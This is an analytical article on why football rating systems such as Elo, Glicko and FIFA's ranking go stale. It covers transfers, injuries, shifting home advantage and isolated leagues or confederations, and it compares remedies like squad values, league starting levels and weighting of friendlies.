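The error is largest in the season's first forecasts. At home to a team that is now its equal, the club should have a 46% chance of winning, with 28% for a draw and 26% for a defeat. The old rating overrates the club by 100 points, and Davidson's model turns this into 57%, 25% and 18%. On average, this raises the forecast's log loss by 0.027. The increase shrinks roughly with the square of the error as the rating adjusts, and averages about 0.011 per match over the club's season. For comparison, the log loss of betting odds was 0.017 lower than that of results-based Elo in Wunderlich and Memmert's test. Most clubs change by less than 100 points in a summer, and a 50-point error raises the log loss by only about a quarter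 as much as a 100-point error.

An injury can make a club's rating too high and then too low. If a club is 50 points weaker for ten matches while its best player is out, its rating falls by only about 12 points, so it is too high throughout. When the player returns, the rating is about 12 points too low, and this error fades just as slowly.

Errors last longer for national teams. In World Football Elo, a team whose matches have an average K of 40 has a time constant of 17 matches, or about two years. FIFA's ranking has a time constant of six years or more, as calculated earlier, which is longer than many players' international careers.

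### Squad values and Elo in European club competitions

Squad values could show that a team has changed before its results do. Transfermarkt's users estimate each player's value. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *England favoured by football fans to win the European Championship* describes the site's values as averages of these estimates, and averaging works because individual errors partly cancel.

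Csurilla and Csató compared squad values with Football Club Elo ratings on 1,503 Champions League and Europa League matches from 2020–21 to 2024–25. They wanted forecasts that a tournament organiser could make before the competition began, so they froze each club's Elo rating on 1 September and used it until the final in May or June. For squad value, they used the logarithm of the ratio between the two clubs' Transfermarkt values from the previous season.

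Elo ratings and squad values were both available for 1,394 matches. The clubs without a squad value had an average Elo rating of 1487, against 1712 for the rest, so the comparison provides little evidence about the weakest entrants. Before each season, Csurilla and Csató refitted an ordered probit model to all earlier seasons. They scored the forecasts on the 600 matches of 2023–24 and 2024–25.

| Forecast | RPS | Log loss |
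|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies | 0.2307 | 1.029 |
| Elo | 0.1973 | 0.932 |
| Squad values | 0.1953 | 0.928 |
| Both measures in one model | 0.1954 | 0.926 |
| Equal average of the Elo and squad-value forecasts | 0.1943 | 0.923 |

Forecasts from squad values were slightly better than Elo's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The average of the two forecasts beat Elo by 0.0030, with a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.0059, but did not significantly beat squad values. The model with both measures also beat Elo significantly, by 0.0019. The evidence for these gains is weak. The average's lead over Elo only just reached significance, in one of eight comparisons, and on log loss its 95% interval included zero.

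Whether Elo or squad values forecast better also changed between seasons. In 2023–24, Elo had the lower (better) RPS, 0.1829 against 0.1851. The paper's table for 2024–25 repeats the 2023–24 figures by mistake, but the combined scores imply that squad values did better that season, with 0.2021 against 0.2068 for Elo.

The design cannot show that the average succeeded because squad values repair stale ratings. The squad values were a season old, so they missed the summer's transfers just as Elo did. Averaging also helps whenever two forecasts of similar quality make different errors. By the averaging formula given earlier, the improvement here implies that the two sets of probabilities typically differed by about nine percentage points. Some of that difference may come from luck in the match results behind the Elo ratings or from players whom Transfermarkt's users misjudged.

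Csurilla and Csató also did not measure how much accuracy was lost by freezing the ratings, since they did not score updated Elo ratings on the same matches. They did show that ratings several months old are still useful, since forecasts from frozen Elo had an RPS 14% lower than forecasts from past frequencies. A direct test of staleness would add squad values from after the transfer window to an updated Elo model, then check whether they improved forecasts most for clubs that had changed many players.

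A master's thesis, *The wisdom of crowds and football players* (2016), also found that forecasts from squad values were about as accurate as Elo forecasts for club matches, but clearly less accurate than betting odds. It covered the English, German and Spanish top divisions from 2013 to 2016.

### Why squad values may help national teams more

Peeters (2018), in *Testing the Wisdom of Crowds in the field*, found that squad values based on Transfermarkt users' valuations forecast international matches more accurately than either Elo or the FIFA ranking of the time, and that using them to place bets would have brought sizeable gains. He also checked whether wishful thinking among the users made the values less accurate, and found no evidence that it did.

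National teams play far fewer matches than clubs, which probably explains much of the difference from club football. Transfermarkt's users can watch each player in dozens of club matches a year, so a squad's value can rise as young players improve, long before the national team has played enough matches for Elo to reflect the improvement. Csurilla and Csató suggest the same explanation but could not test it.

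Wang (2015), in *Modelling Association Football (Soccer) Results Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, describes an earlier version of Peeters's study, which covered competitive internationals from 2008 to 2014. Its model appeared to beat bookmakers' odds, but Wang points out that the model was fitted to the same matches it was judged on, so that version did not test real forecasts.

Wang used nearly the same data, 1,048 matches, and found that squad values explained results better when both teams were European. More than 70% of Transfermarkt users who had named a favourite club supported a German one, and players in leagues that few users follow receive fewer estimates. Squad values therefore deserve less trust for teams whose players receive few estimates.

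### Ratings that follow the players

A squad value counts everyone at the club, including players who are injured or on the bench. Arntzen and Hvattum's player ratings avoid this problem by covering only the starting eleven. They are a version of plus-minus, which credits players for their team's goal difference while they are on the pitch.

A team rating that averages the ratings of its players changes as soon as the line-up does. Replacing a player with a lower-rated one lowers the average by one-eleventh of the difference between their ratings, and the average recovers when the first player returns. A new signing keeps the rating he earned at his old club.

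Used alone, the player ratings were about as accurate as Elo. Combining the two gave the most accurate forecasts, probably because player ratings reflect changes in personnel, while Elo can capture team-wide strengths such as good coaching. Arntzen and Hvattum made the forecasts in two ways, with an ordered logit and with a simulation of each team's scoring rate, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two methods.

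*Forecasting football match results using a player rating based model* (Holmes and McHale, 2024) also derives team strength from players' abilities, and reports significant positive returns from betting. Wang, however, found that using the average value of the starting eleven instead of the whole squad barely improved the fit for national teams, perhaps because coaches usually pick the most valuable players anyway.

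### When home advantage changes

An outdated home bonus would distort the forecasts even if every team's rating were right. Shelopugin and Sirotkin measured home advantage in domestic leagues around the world as the difference between the average league points won by home and away teams. The table's last column converts each difference into points on Elo's 400-point scale, assuming the teams are equally strong.

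| Season | Home edge in league points per match | Approximate Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | 0.65 | 76 |
| 2018 | 0.49 | 57 |
| 2020 | 0.36 | 42 |
| 2020, five top European leagues only | 0.15 | 17 |
| 2025 | 0.39 | 45 |

Most matches in the 2020 season were played without spectators, including almost all of those in the top five European leagues. Home advantage in those five leagues that season was less than a quarter of what it had been across leagues worldwide in the early 2000s. Shelopugin and Sirotkin cite earlier research which found that referees favour the home side less in an empty stadium.

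Crowds have returned since the pandemic, but home advantage has recovered only slightly. It was already falling before the pandemic, and part of that fall coincided with the arrival of video assistant referees in the top European leagues. Shelopugin and Sirotkin doubt that video referees caused it, because home advantage also fell in second divisions, most of which didn't have them.

An old home bonus can therefore be badly wrong. In Davidson's model with a draw parameter of 0.8, a bonus of 100 points gives equal teams a home edge of 0.61 league points per match. Matching the 2025 figure would require a bonus of about 64 points, which would lower the home team's chance of winning from 46% to 42%. Keeping the old bonus would raise log loss by about 0.004 per match. This is less than the average increase for the club that lost 100 points of strength, but it applies to every match with a home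 team.

Csurilla and Csató's forecasts may have had the opposite problem. When their two forecasts are averaged equally, the mean home-win chance for the 600 test matches was 47%, but home teams won 51%. The model allowed for restricted crowds but had few ordinary matches for estimating the normal home bonus. In a separate calculation from matches with unrestricted crowds, the best bonus was 40 points at the start of 2022–23, 66 a year later and 73 the year after that. The first estimate used only 248 matches and has a standard error of roughly 20 points, so some of the rise may be noise.

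Refitting the home bonus every season keeps it current but makes it less precise. An estimate of the home edge from one season of 380 matches is only accurate to within about 0.26 league points either way, which is more than the whole decline from the early 2000s to 2018 in the table. Pooling several leagues makes the estimate more precise, as does including older seasons at a lower weight. Shelopugin and Sirotkin halve a match's weight after about 3.4 seasons.

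Some changes are known before kick-off, so a forecaster can adjust for them without waiting for results. Shelopugin and Sirotkin divide the home bonus into a part for the crowd and a part for the visitors' travel, using 21,549 club matches without spectators to tell them apart. On average, the crowd is worth about 35 points on a 400-point scale and travel about 41. Their model removes the crowd part when there are no spectators and halves it when attendance is limited. If the home club has to use another stadium, the model halves the crowd part and removes the travel part.

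### Raising K

The simplest fix for stale ratings is a larger K, but it makes every rating noisier, including those of teams that have not changed. The next table follows the club that lost 100 points. The luck column gives the typical error that chance results cause in settled ratings, and the last two columns combine that error with what remains of the 100 points.

| K | Error left after 10 matches | Error left after 38 matches | Typical error from luck | Combined error after 10 | Combined error after 38 |
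|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75 | 34 | 42 | 86 | 54 |
| 40 | 56 | 11 | 59 | 81 | 60 |
| 60 | 42 | 4 | 72 | 84 | 72 |

Even for a club that has changed this much, a larger K brings little benefit. After ten matches the combined error is nearly the same for all three values of K, and after a full season it is lowest with K = 20. For clubs that have not changed, a larger K only adds noise. Draws somewhat reduce the errors due to luck, which helps the larger values a little.

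A larger K makes more sense if most teams keep changing. Shelopugin and Sirotkin's best Elo setting was K = 80 for national teams and K = 35 for clubs. The rule that K should be twice the drift per match implies that clubs would drift by about 110 points over 38 matches, and national teams by about 80 points a year, since they play roughly four matches a year in this dataset, which excludes friendlies. Both figures may be too high, because every team in this version of Elo started with the same rating, and a large K also corrects bad starting values faster.

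### Pulling ratings towards the mean

Some systems move every rating part of the way back to the average between seasons. *Predicting outcomes for games of skill* (2018), which is about a different sport, borrowed this method from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Its forecasts of the winning margin were best when it kept 60% of each rating, and its forecasts of total points were best when it kept 70%.

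These percentages need not suit football, where rich clubs can stay strong for decades. Suppose a league's average rating is 1500 and the forecaster keeps 80% of each club's distance from it. The results depend on which clubs have really changed:

| Old rating | True strength after the summer | New rating | Error before the pull | Error after the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1600 | 1660 | 100 | 60 |
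| 1700 | 1700 | 1660 | 0 | −40 |
| 1400 | 1300 | 1420 | 100 | 120 |

Pulling ratings toward the mean helps when a club's strength has moved in that direction, but it makes an accurate rating worse and adds to the error when a club has moved away from the mean. It can improve forecasts on average if strong clubs tend to decline and weak ones to improve, but it doesn't identify which clubs actually did so.

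Pulling ratings toward an average between seasons can also correct the same error twice. Large rating gaps are partly due to luck, and a wider forecasting scale already allows for that, so a forecaster who adds the pull should also refit the scale. In a system that covers several leagues, each club should be pulled toward the average of its own league, because a shared average would make strong and weak leagues look more alike than they are.

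### Adding uncertainty after the transfer window

In Glicko, a forecaster can keep a team's rating unchanged and raise its rating deviation (RD), so that the next few results count for more. Shelopugin and Sirotkin's earlier model did this at the start of each season. Their 2026 version adds 16 points of RD in first divisions and 34 in second divisions, where squads change more between seasons.

These additions raise a club's RD of 60 to 76 or 94. In standard Glicko, the equivalent K for the next match rises from about 20 to 31 or 47. If nothing else adds uncertainty, the RD returns to 60 after about 13 matches in the first division and 20 in the second, and K falls back with it, so the ratings are noisier for only part of the season.

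The seasonal increase had little benefit in their test. Removing it raised log loss in domestic matches by 0.0014 on their averaged yes-or-no measure, compared with 0.0094 for removing home advantage. Forecasts for international club matches improved slightly without the seasonal increase. Separate increases for each league did not help, and Glicko-2's volatility gave no useful improvement.

*An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* tested a similar repair, a "structural shock" that can change the rating itself as well as the RD and volatility. Used alone, the shock improved the published Brier score by 0.33% and the RPS by less than 0.1% on 1,140 Premier League matches. Such small gains could be due to chance. The framework also applies its shocks fairly generally, although transfers and new managers affect some clubs much more than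 others.

Extra uncertainty is most useful when the forecaster knows that a team has changed but not whether it has become better or worse. A new coach is a good example, because the change does not directly affect the squad's value.

### Adding squad or player data

Squad data can show whether a club has become stronger or weaker before it plays a match. Suppose Elo gives a weakened club a 57% chance of winning and an up-to-date squad-value model gives it 46%. An equal average gives 51.5%, which halves Elo's error if the 46% is correct. Csurilla and Csató used earlier forecasts to choose the weights and gave squad values 35% to 40%, but this weighting did no better than an equal average.

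Silver Bulletin's *How we calculate our PELE ratings* describes a working system of this kind for national teams. Every day, the system moves each rating slightly towards a level estimated from the players' market values and ages. The estimate covers 23 players and gives full weight to the likely starting eleven. Silver Bulletin assumes that young teams will improve and old ones will decline. It set the speed of this daily adjustment by checking which factors had predicted changes in ratings over the following two years.

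The system also uses a slightly larger K, so that a team can offset the pull if it keeps playing better than its squad value suggests. On average, the squad data and other adjustments in this second stage change a rating by only about 25 points. That is consistent with results already containing most of the information, but a few teams' ratings may change much more. Silver Bulletin notes that one player, Erling Haaland, clearly raises Norway's rating.

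Accounting for squad changes takes more data and more judgement. Silver Bulletin found that market values underrate countries whose good players often stay in domestic leagues, including Mexico, Japan and Saudi Arabia, and had to correct for this. Transfermarkt's coverage begins only around 2005, so market-value ratings cannot be tested on earlier teams. Ratings based on the starting eleven require line-ups for every past match, and the forecaster must predict the next line-up or wait until the club announces it.

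Updating ratings from betting odds can also correct stale ratings. Wunderlich and Memmert's odds-based Elo used a K of 175, which gives a time constant of about four matches. If the odds reflected the club's decline at once, only about 8 of the 100 excess points would remain after ten matches. But the ratings would then depend on the betting market, and independence from it is one of Elo's main attractions.

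### Finding stale ratings in a calibration check

Checking calibration by time of season can show whether staleness is a problem in a particular system. The forecaster compares actual and expected scores, as before, but only for teams that have probably declined. If the ratings are stale, these teams fall well short of their expected scores in August and come closer to them as the season goes on. The table shows this pattern for the club that lost 100 points, against opponents that are now its equals on neutral ground.

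| Matches since the decline | Rating error | Expected score from Elo | True average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| 10 | 75 | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| 19 | 58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| 38 | 34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

One club is not enough to reveal this, because its average shortfall over its first ten matches would be about 0.12, with a standard error of 0.14. With 50 such clubs, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the shortfall is obvious. Even if the clubs had lost only 40 points each, the shortfall would be about 0.05, or two and a half standard errors.

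A test for stale ratings must select clubs by something known before the season, such as a large fall in squad value, rather than by their final league position. Averaging the forecast errors over every club would hide the problem, because when one team does worse than forecast in a match, its opponent does better by the same amount, and the two errors cancel.

The timing of forecast errors helps to identify their cause. Errors from stale team ratings shrink during the season as new results update the ratings, then return after the next summer. An outdated home bonus skews forecasts for home teams in every month. If ratings are frozen in September, as in Csurilla and Csató's study, errors should tend to grow towards spring as the teams continue to change.

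Hubáček's comparison of ratings and goal models by time of season gives a further clue about staleness. To look for it in Elo itself, a forecaster could compare Elo forecasts with betting odds month by month. If the gap was widest in August and narrowed by spring, that would suggest the odds reflected summer changes that the ratings had not yet absorbed.

Shelopugin and Sirotkin's calibration check suggests that ratings may have been stale for two whole leagues. Saudi clubs began signing star players in 2023, and in international matches from 2021 onwards they scored 0.051 more per match than forecast. Ukrainian clubs, which lost many players after 2022 and had to play home matches abroad, scored 0.082 less. Both differences are consistent with ratings that react too slowly, but they are only 1.6 and 2.3 standard errors from zero, and in a check of 142 leagues a few differences of that size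 would appear by chance.

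## International ratings built on too few matches

Ratings for international football can fail in two ways. A national team may have played too few matches for its rating to settle, a problem that any further match helps to correct. A whole league or confederation may also be rated too high or too low, even if its members have played each other thousands of times, because only matches against outsiders can correct the group's overall level.

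### Most FIFA ratings have not settled

On FIFA's scale, the time constant is about 42 matches for qualifiers (K = 25) and about 104 for friendlies inside the official calendar windows (K = 10). An average national team plays eight or nine matches a year, so one time constant would last about five years if the team played only qualifiers, or twelve if it played only friendlies.

Real schedules mix different kinds of match, so it is easier to add up what each one contributes. A single match completes K/1,042 of a time constant:

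| Match | K | Share of a time constant |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly outside the windows | 5 | 0.5% |
| Friendly inside the windows | 10 | 1.0% |
| Qualifier | 25 | 2.4% |
| Continental championship, before the quarter-finals | 35 | 3.4% |
| World Cup, before the quarter-finals | 50 | 4.8% |

A team that plays 30 qualifiers and 20 friendlies inside international match windows over six years reaches 91% of one time constant. Reaching the final of a 32-team World Cup would add another 36 percentage points, but few teams do.

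Szczecinski counted how many time constants each team in FIFA's ranking had completed. On average, 37% of a starting error remains after one time constant and 14% after two. By 2020 no team had completed one. By 2024, six years after the new formula began, 80% of teams had still not completed one, and 98% had not completed two. Most ratings in 2024 therefore still depended heavily on the team's place in the old ranking in June 2018. Weak teams' ratings settle most slowly, because these teams seldom qualify for the tournaments with a high K and play few matches of any kind.

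FIFA's evenly spaced starting values put the strongest and weakest teams too close together, and match results have gradually widened the gap since. Suppose two teams should be 600 points apart but started 300 apart. After one time constant, the gap would be about 490 points, and FIFA's formula would give the stronger team an expected score of 0.87 instead of 0.91. In Szczecinski and Roatis's data, the standard deviation of the ratings grew from 220 points in June 2018 to 250 in October 2021.

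Szczecinski and Roatis also found that a scale of 400 would have suited FIFA's starting values better than 600. With a smaller scale, the same starting gap implies a bigger difference in expected score, so the ratings don't have to spread out as much. When all matches had the same weight, the smaller scale lowered log loss from 0.933 to 0.917. They expect this advantage to disappear once the teams have played enough matches.

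The scale that gives the best forecasts can show whether ratings have settled. Settled ratings need a scale somewhat wider than the nominal one, while FIFA's ratings needed a narrower one. When Szczecinski re-estimated the scale continually from the latest 100 matches, it widened over the years as the ratings spread out. Forecasts with this moving scale had a log loss of 0.891, the same as the best fixed model. But rescaling changes every gap between ratings by the same proportion, so it can't correct the rating of a team that started too low.

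A few teams have played too few matches to give much basis for a rating. Szczecinski and Roatis list Tonga with three wins and no other results between June 2018 and October 2021, Eritrea with two defeats and American Samoa with four. A model fitted to make past results as probable as possible would rate Tonga infinitely strong. Szczecinski and Roatis prevented this by penalising extreme ratings. Elo avoids the problem by changing ratings only slightly after each match, so a team with so few matches stays close to its starting rating.

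A longer match history, such as the one Rezaei and Samadi used, largely fixes this problem. But even a settled rating can be too high or too low relative to those of teams on other continents.

### Why closed pools keep the wrong level

Elo moves points from one team to another, so matches within a league can't change the league's average rating. Suppose the clubs in two 20-club leagues all start at 1500, but those in the strong league should average 1600 and those in the weak league 1400. After several seasons, domestic results will have put the clubs in each league in roughly the right order, with roughly the right gaps, but each league will still average 1500.

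Elo then rates the weak league's champion at 1650 when it should be 1550, and a mid-table club in the strong league at 1500 when it should be 1600. If the two meet on neutral ground, Elo gives the champion an expected score of 0.70, when the correct figure is 0.43.

A match like this corrects very little of the error. With K = 20, the champion loses an average of 5.5 points, which lowers the average of its 20-club league by less than 0.3 points. The strong league's average rises by the same amount, so the 200-point error shrinks by about 0.55 points. Removing 63% of the error would take about 350 matches between the two leagues, or 35 years at ten matches a year.

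After the champion loses abroad, its rating is slightly too low compared with those of its domestic rivals, so it gains points from them over the following months. This spreads the correction to mid-table clubs that never play abroad, but by the next international match the champion will have recovered most of the points it lost.

Olesker-Taylor gives a general version of this argument by treating the schedule as a network. Each team is a point, and the strength of the link between two teams is how often they meet. The network's spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix, is small when the network consists of groups with weak links between them. The bound on the squared error of the ratings, averaged over time, is inversely proportional to the product of the number of matches and the spectral gap.

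Suppose 1% of all matches in the two-league example are between the leagues. If any two of the 40 clubs were equally likely to meet instead, about half the matches would be between the leagues and the spectral gap would be about 50 times as large. By this bound, the divided schedule needs about 50 times as many matches to guarantee the same accuracy. More domestic matches help only if the matches between leagues increase with them.

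Some leagues play far more matches against foreign clubs than others. Shelopugin and Sirotkin count 214 in the last three seasons for the English first division, 30 for the Iraqi one and two for Fiji's. With K = 35, a league of 20 clubs needs about 400 matches against correctly rated outsiders to remove 63% of the error in its average rating. At these rates, English clubs would take between five and six years to play that many, and Iraqi clubs would take about 40.

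National teams have the same problem on a larger scale. World Cup finals made up only 3.9% of the competitive internationals in Shelopugin and Sirotkin's data, and some of those were between teams from the same confederation.

### What league levels add to forecasts

Shelopugin and Sirotkin tested a remedy on 1.2 million matches played by 8,402 clubs between January 2000 and September 2026. The clubs came from 252 leagues in 166 countries, and less than 3% of the matches were international. Their version of Glicko starts each club at a level fitted to its league instead of at a common value. The fitted levels had a standard deviation of about 250 points, so starting all leagues at the same level would be a serious mistake.

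Shelopugin and Sirotkin couldn't estimate these levels from domestic matches, so they moved both of a country's divisions up or down together to find the level that best explained its clubs' international results. They fitted the levels on seasons before 2021 and kept the later ones for the test. The next table also covers national teams, which start at the level of their confederation. The goal model combines expected goals from boosted trees with scoring rates that change with the score. The figures are averages of three yes-or-no log losses, so they are lower than ordinary log losses.

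| Test matches | Number | Elo | Goal model | Modified Glicko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic club matches | 301,671 | 0.591 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| International club matches | 9,481 | 0.598 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| National teams, all matches | 3,637 | 0.511 | 0.519 | 0.500 |
| National teams, final tournaments | 592 | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.545 |

In domestic matches, modified Glicko beat Elo by 0.006 and was about as accurate as the goal model. In international club matches, it beat Elo by 0.043, with a 95% interval from 0.039 to 0.047. The RPS fell by more than 11%, from 0.216 to 0.191. Earlier comparisons of good forecasting methods on domestic matches found differences of a few per cent at most.

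League levels account for nearly all of the international lead. When Shelopugin and Sirotkin removed them and started every club at the same rating, log loss rose by 0.044 in international matches but only 0.0005 in domestic ones. Re-estimating the model's shared settings hardly reduced the increase. The smaller lead in domestic matches must have other causes, such as the use of expected goals and the extra uncertainty added each summer.

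The Elo system in this test started every club at the same rating, and modified Glicko without its league levels did no better. So the result is not evidence against Elo's update rule. An Elo system with good starting levels might have closed most of the gap, but Shelopugin and Sirotkin did not test one. They did show that equal starting ratings can spoil international forecasts even after more than 20 years of results.

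The goal model also did worse than modified Glicko in international club matches, by about 0.008. It relied mainly on clubs' recent scoring records, which came mostly from matches against domestic opponents. Averaging the two forecasts clearly helped in domestic matches but made no significant difference in international ones.

Some league levels were still wrong. Over 181 matches in international competition, Japanese clubs scored 0.111 more per match than the model expected. This gap is more than three standard errors and corresponds to a league level roughly 100 points too low. It is unlikely to be chance, even among 142 leagues, and Shelopugin and Sirotkin could not explain it.

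A single rating for a whole league can also mislead. Shelopugin and Sirotkin rank leagues by a weighted average of their eight strongest clubs, which puts the Saudi first division slightly ahead of the Brazilian one, at 2093 against 2067. But the median Brazilian club is 120 points stronger than the median Saudi club. A forecast should therefore use the two clubs' own ratings, with a league average as at most a starting point for clubs without a history.

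### Confederation levels and FIFA's ranking

For national teams, modified Glicko beat Elo by 0.011 across all test matches and by 0.037 in final tournaments. The tournament figure comes from only 592 matches and has a 95% interval of 0.020 to 0.053. The goal model did worse than Elo across all matches.

The confederation levels matter most in final tournaments. Removing them raised the model's log loss by 0.028 in those matches and 0.007 overall, or by 0.021 and 0.004 after Shelopugin and Sirotkin let the other settings adjust. The levels explain more than half of the model's lead over Elo in final tournaments, but less than half across all matches. The evidence for starting levels is clearer for clubs.

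The fitted levels themselves are far apart:

| Confederation | Starting level relative to Europe |
|---|---|
| South America | +415 |
| Europe | 0 |
| Africa | −295 |
| Asia | −653 |
| North and Central America | −700 |
| Oceania | −1,153 |

These numbers are starting ratings and don't measure how strong each continent's best teams are now. Europe has more than 50 national teams, including some of the weakest in the world, while South America has ten, none very weak. Germany and San Marino started at the same rating, but after enough matches within Europe their ratings are far apart.

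After the 2026 World Cup, Spain, Argentina, France and England were the top four in both Shelopugin and Sirotkin's ratings and FIFA's ranking. But the model placed Japan 27th and the United States 34th, while FIFA's table of 18 November 2026 had them 17th and 16th.

Two differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. The United States had played many of its recent matches at home, and FIFA's formula gives a home win full credit. FIFA also counts friendlies, which the other ratings leave out. But Shelopugin and Sirotkin did not score forecasts from FIFA's ranking on the same matches, so the disagreement doesn't show which is more accurate. Their model underrated Japanese clubs, so it may also rank Japan's national team too low.

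### Drift between the pools

A league's ratings can start at the correct level and drift away from it later. If a rule adds points to the league every season, its average rating rises, and only international matches can bring it back down.

An earlier version of Shelopugin and Sirotkin's model estimated the rating changes at promotion and relegation separately for each league, and in some leagues it gave promoted clubs more points than it took from relegated ones. If three promoted clubs gain 60 points each and three relegated clubs lose 40 each, the two divisions together gain 60 points a season. Over 25 seasons that adds 1,500 points, or about 38 for each of 40 clubs. The rise would not show up in domestic forecasts, because most of it is common to all the clubs.

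The new version uses one number per country, 38 points on average. A promoted club gains that amount and a relegated club loses it, so the total stays the same when as many clubs go up as go down. The adjustment had almost no effect on log loss, since its purpose is to keep league levels stable. Promoted clubs scored almost exactly as forecast in their first season. Relegated clubs scored 0.021 less per match than forecast, so the model still overrates them slightly.

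The model has no recent results for clubs that arrive from below the second division, so it starts each one 90 points above the average of the clubs that have just left the league. The bonus makes sense because departing clubs have often had bad luck or a temporary collapse, which leaves their ratings too low. It adds a few points to the league's total each season. Shelopugin and Sirotkin tried taking those points from the remaining clubs to keep the total constant, but this made forecasts worse for newcomers, relegated clubs and international matches.

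FIFA's special rules for shoot-outs and knockout defeats also add points to the overall total. A shoot-out, for example, gives the two teams a combined score of 1.25 instead of 1. Szczecinski and Roatis found that these rules added 1,739 points in 124 matches by October 2021, about 14 points a match. If those points were spread evenly over 210 teams, each would gain only about eight, and no forecast would change because the rating differences between teams would stay the same.

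The new points are spread unevenly, however. If two equally rated teams meet in the semi-final of a continental championship and one wins in normal time, the winner gains 20 points and the loser keeps its rating. Almost all of those points stay within the confederation. They would raise the average rating of South America's ten teams by two points, but that of Europe's 55 by less than half a point.

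*The allocation of FIFA World Cup slots* (2023), which applies FIFA's formula to whole confederations, describes a possible vicious circle. A confederation with many World Cup places is more likely to have teams in the knockout rounds, where it can't lose rating points. Its high rating could then justify keeping those places. The argument is theoretical, and the total rating inflation so far is small, but it grows with every tournament unless matches between confederations correct it.

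### Leagues with no outside matches

Some leagues have no current link to the rest of the world. Shelopugin and Sirotkin found six that had no matches against other leagues and no promotion or relegation in the last three seasons: the top leagues of Yemen, Sri Lanka, Palestine, Macao and Bermuda, and Mexico's second division. The model still rates their clubs, but the level of each league is little more than its starting value. Shelopugin and Sirotkin left these leagues out of their published table.

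They also left out the Russian leagues. Promotion and relegation connect the two Russian divisions, but Russian clubs have played almost no international matches since 2022. The Russian clubs may have become stronger or weaker as a group since then, and domestic results can't show it.

Forecasts of matches between two Russian clubs should be as good as before. A forecast of a Russian club against a Turkish or Spanish one would rest on evidence from before 2022. If the true level of Russian clubs had fallen by 100 points, the Russian side in a match rated as even would have an expected score of 0.36 instead of 0.5. The first few matches after a return would correct little of this error, because each one moves the league's average rating by a fraction of a point.

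### Friendlies as evidence

Friendlies are one of the few ways for national teams from different confederations to meet outside the World Cup, so they are valuable for comparing continents. About a third of the internationals in Szczecinski and Roatis's data were friendlies (1,019 of 2,964). But FIFA gives friendlies a low K, so their results change its ranking very little.

The usual reason for giving friendlies a low weight is that teams don't always try their hardest in them. Suppose a team plays equal numbers of friendlies and qualifiers, and its experimental line-ups make it 100 points weaker in friendlies. If both kinds of match had the same weight, K, its rating would settle about 50 points below its full strength. With FIFA's values of 10 for friendlies and 25 for qualifiers, it would settle about 29 points below. If its opponents also experiment, some of the error cancels.

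FIFA's old formula also gave teams a reason to avoid friendlies, because even a win in one could lower a team's average. Romania therefore hired a ranking consultant and played only one friendly in the year before the draw for the 2018 World Cup qualifiers. The formula also hurt tournament hosts, which qualified automatically and so had few competitive matches. Brazil fell to 22nd before hosting the 2014 World Cup, where it finished fourth.

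Under the current formula, a win never lowers a team's rating, but a coach who plans to experiment still has a small reason to avoid a friendly. If experimenting makes the team play 100 FIFA points below its rating against an equally rated opponent, it will lose about one point on average with K = 10. A larger K would make the ratings respond more to each friendly, but it would also increase this expected loss.

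The results themselves suggest that friendlies deserve more weight in a forecasting system. Szczecinski and Roatis fitted one fixed strength per team to the whole period and forecast each match from all the others. This avoids the unsettled starting values that complicated their other test. With FIFA's weights the log loss was 0.960, and with equal weights it was 0.948. They then searched for the best weights in a model with home advantage and realistic draws:

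| Match | FIFA's weight | Best-fitting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly outside the windows | 1 | 1 |
| Friendly inside the windows | 2 | 0.8 |
| Nations League group match | 3 | 0.7 |
| Qualifier | 5 | 1.0 |
| Continental championship, before the quarter-finals | 7 | 1.2 |

Even these weights did not improve log loss over equal weights, so a friendly was about as informative as a qualifier. The method used later matches to forecast earlier ones, so it measures how much information the results contain, not how well anyone could have forecast them at the time. It also averages over all friendlies, and some are surely less informative than others.

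World Football Elo, like Rezaei and Samadi, counts friendlies but gives them less weight, with a K of 20 compared with 60 for the World Cup. Shelopugin and Sirotkin excluded friendlies, so their confederation levels depend mainly on World Cup matches. They found that weighting competitive matches by importance did not improve forecasts, but their results do not show whether adding friendlies would have made the levels more accurate.

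### Comparing the repairs

The evidence is strongest for giving each league its own starting level. This removed almost all of the extra error in international club matches without making domestic forecasts less accurate. An Elo system can do this without changing its update rule. The forecaster only has to add a different constant for each league at the start and give teams that join later a sensible entry rating.

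Starting levels have to be estimated from the same scarce matches. For countries with fewer than 30 international matches, Shelopugin and Sirotkin capped the starting level at 1400, below the world average of 1500, because leagues with little international history tend to be weak. The cap is a reasonable guess rather than a measured value. When they gave each national team its own starting value and home advantage, the model fitted the training matches too closely and forecast new ones no better.

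Giving international matches extra weight makes better use of the limited evidence. When Shelopugin and Sirotkin fitted the league levels, they counted a continental club match four times as much as a domestic match and a Club World Cup match ten times as much. A weight of four raises the share of international matches in the training data from under 3% to about 10%. The weights keep the many domestic results from dominating the fit, but Shelopugin and Sirotkin chose them by judgement and did not test alternatives.

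Giving international matches extra weight in the fitting is different from raising K for them. A higher K makes one club's rating jump after a single result, even if the result was partly luck, and most of the change then passes to its domestic rivals. The extra weight adjusts one number shared by the whole country, using all its international results together, so much of the luck averages out.

More international matches would help every method. The Conference League has added matches between clubs from different European leagues since 2021–22, and the Club World Cup grew to 32 clubs in 2025. Before that expansion, clubs from different confederations met only a few times a year in official competition. Shelopugin and Sirotkin expect estimates of each continent's level to become more reliable as more of these tournaments are played.

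Stating a rating's uncertainty is honest but does little to correct the rating. Some systems use a simple threshold, such as FootballDatabase, a website that publishes Elo-type club ratings and calls a rating provisional until the club has played 30 matches. How much 30 matches can correct a rating depends on the system. They complete 86% of a time constant with K = 20 on a 400-point scale, but only 29% with K = 10 on FIFA's scale. A club can also pass the threshold without ever having played abroad.

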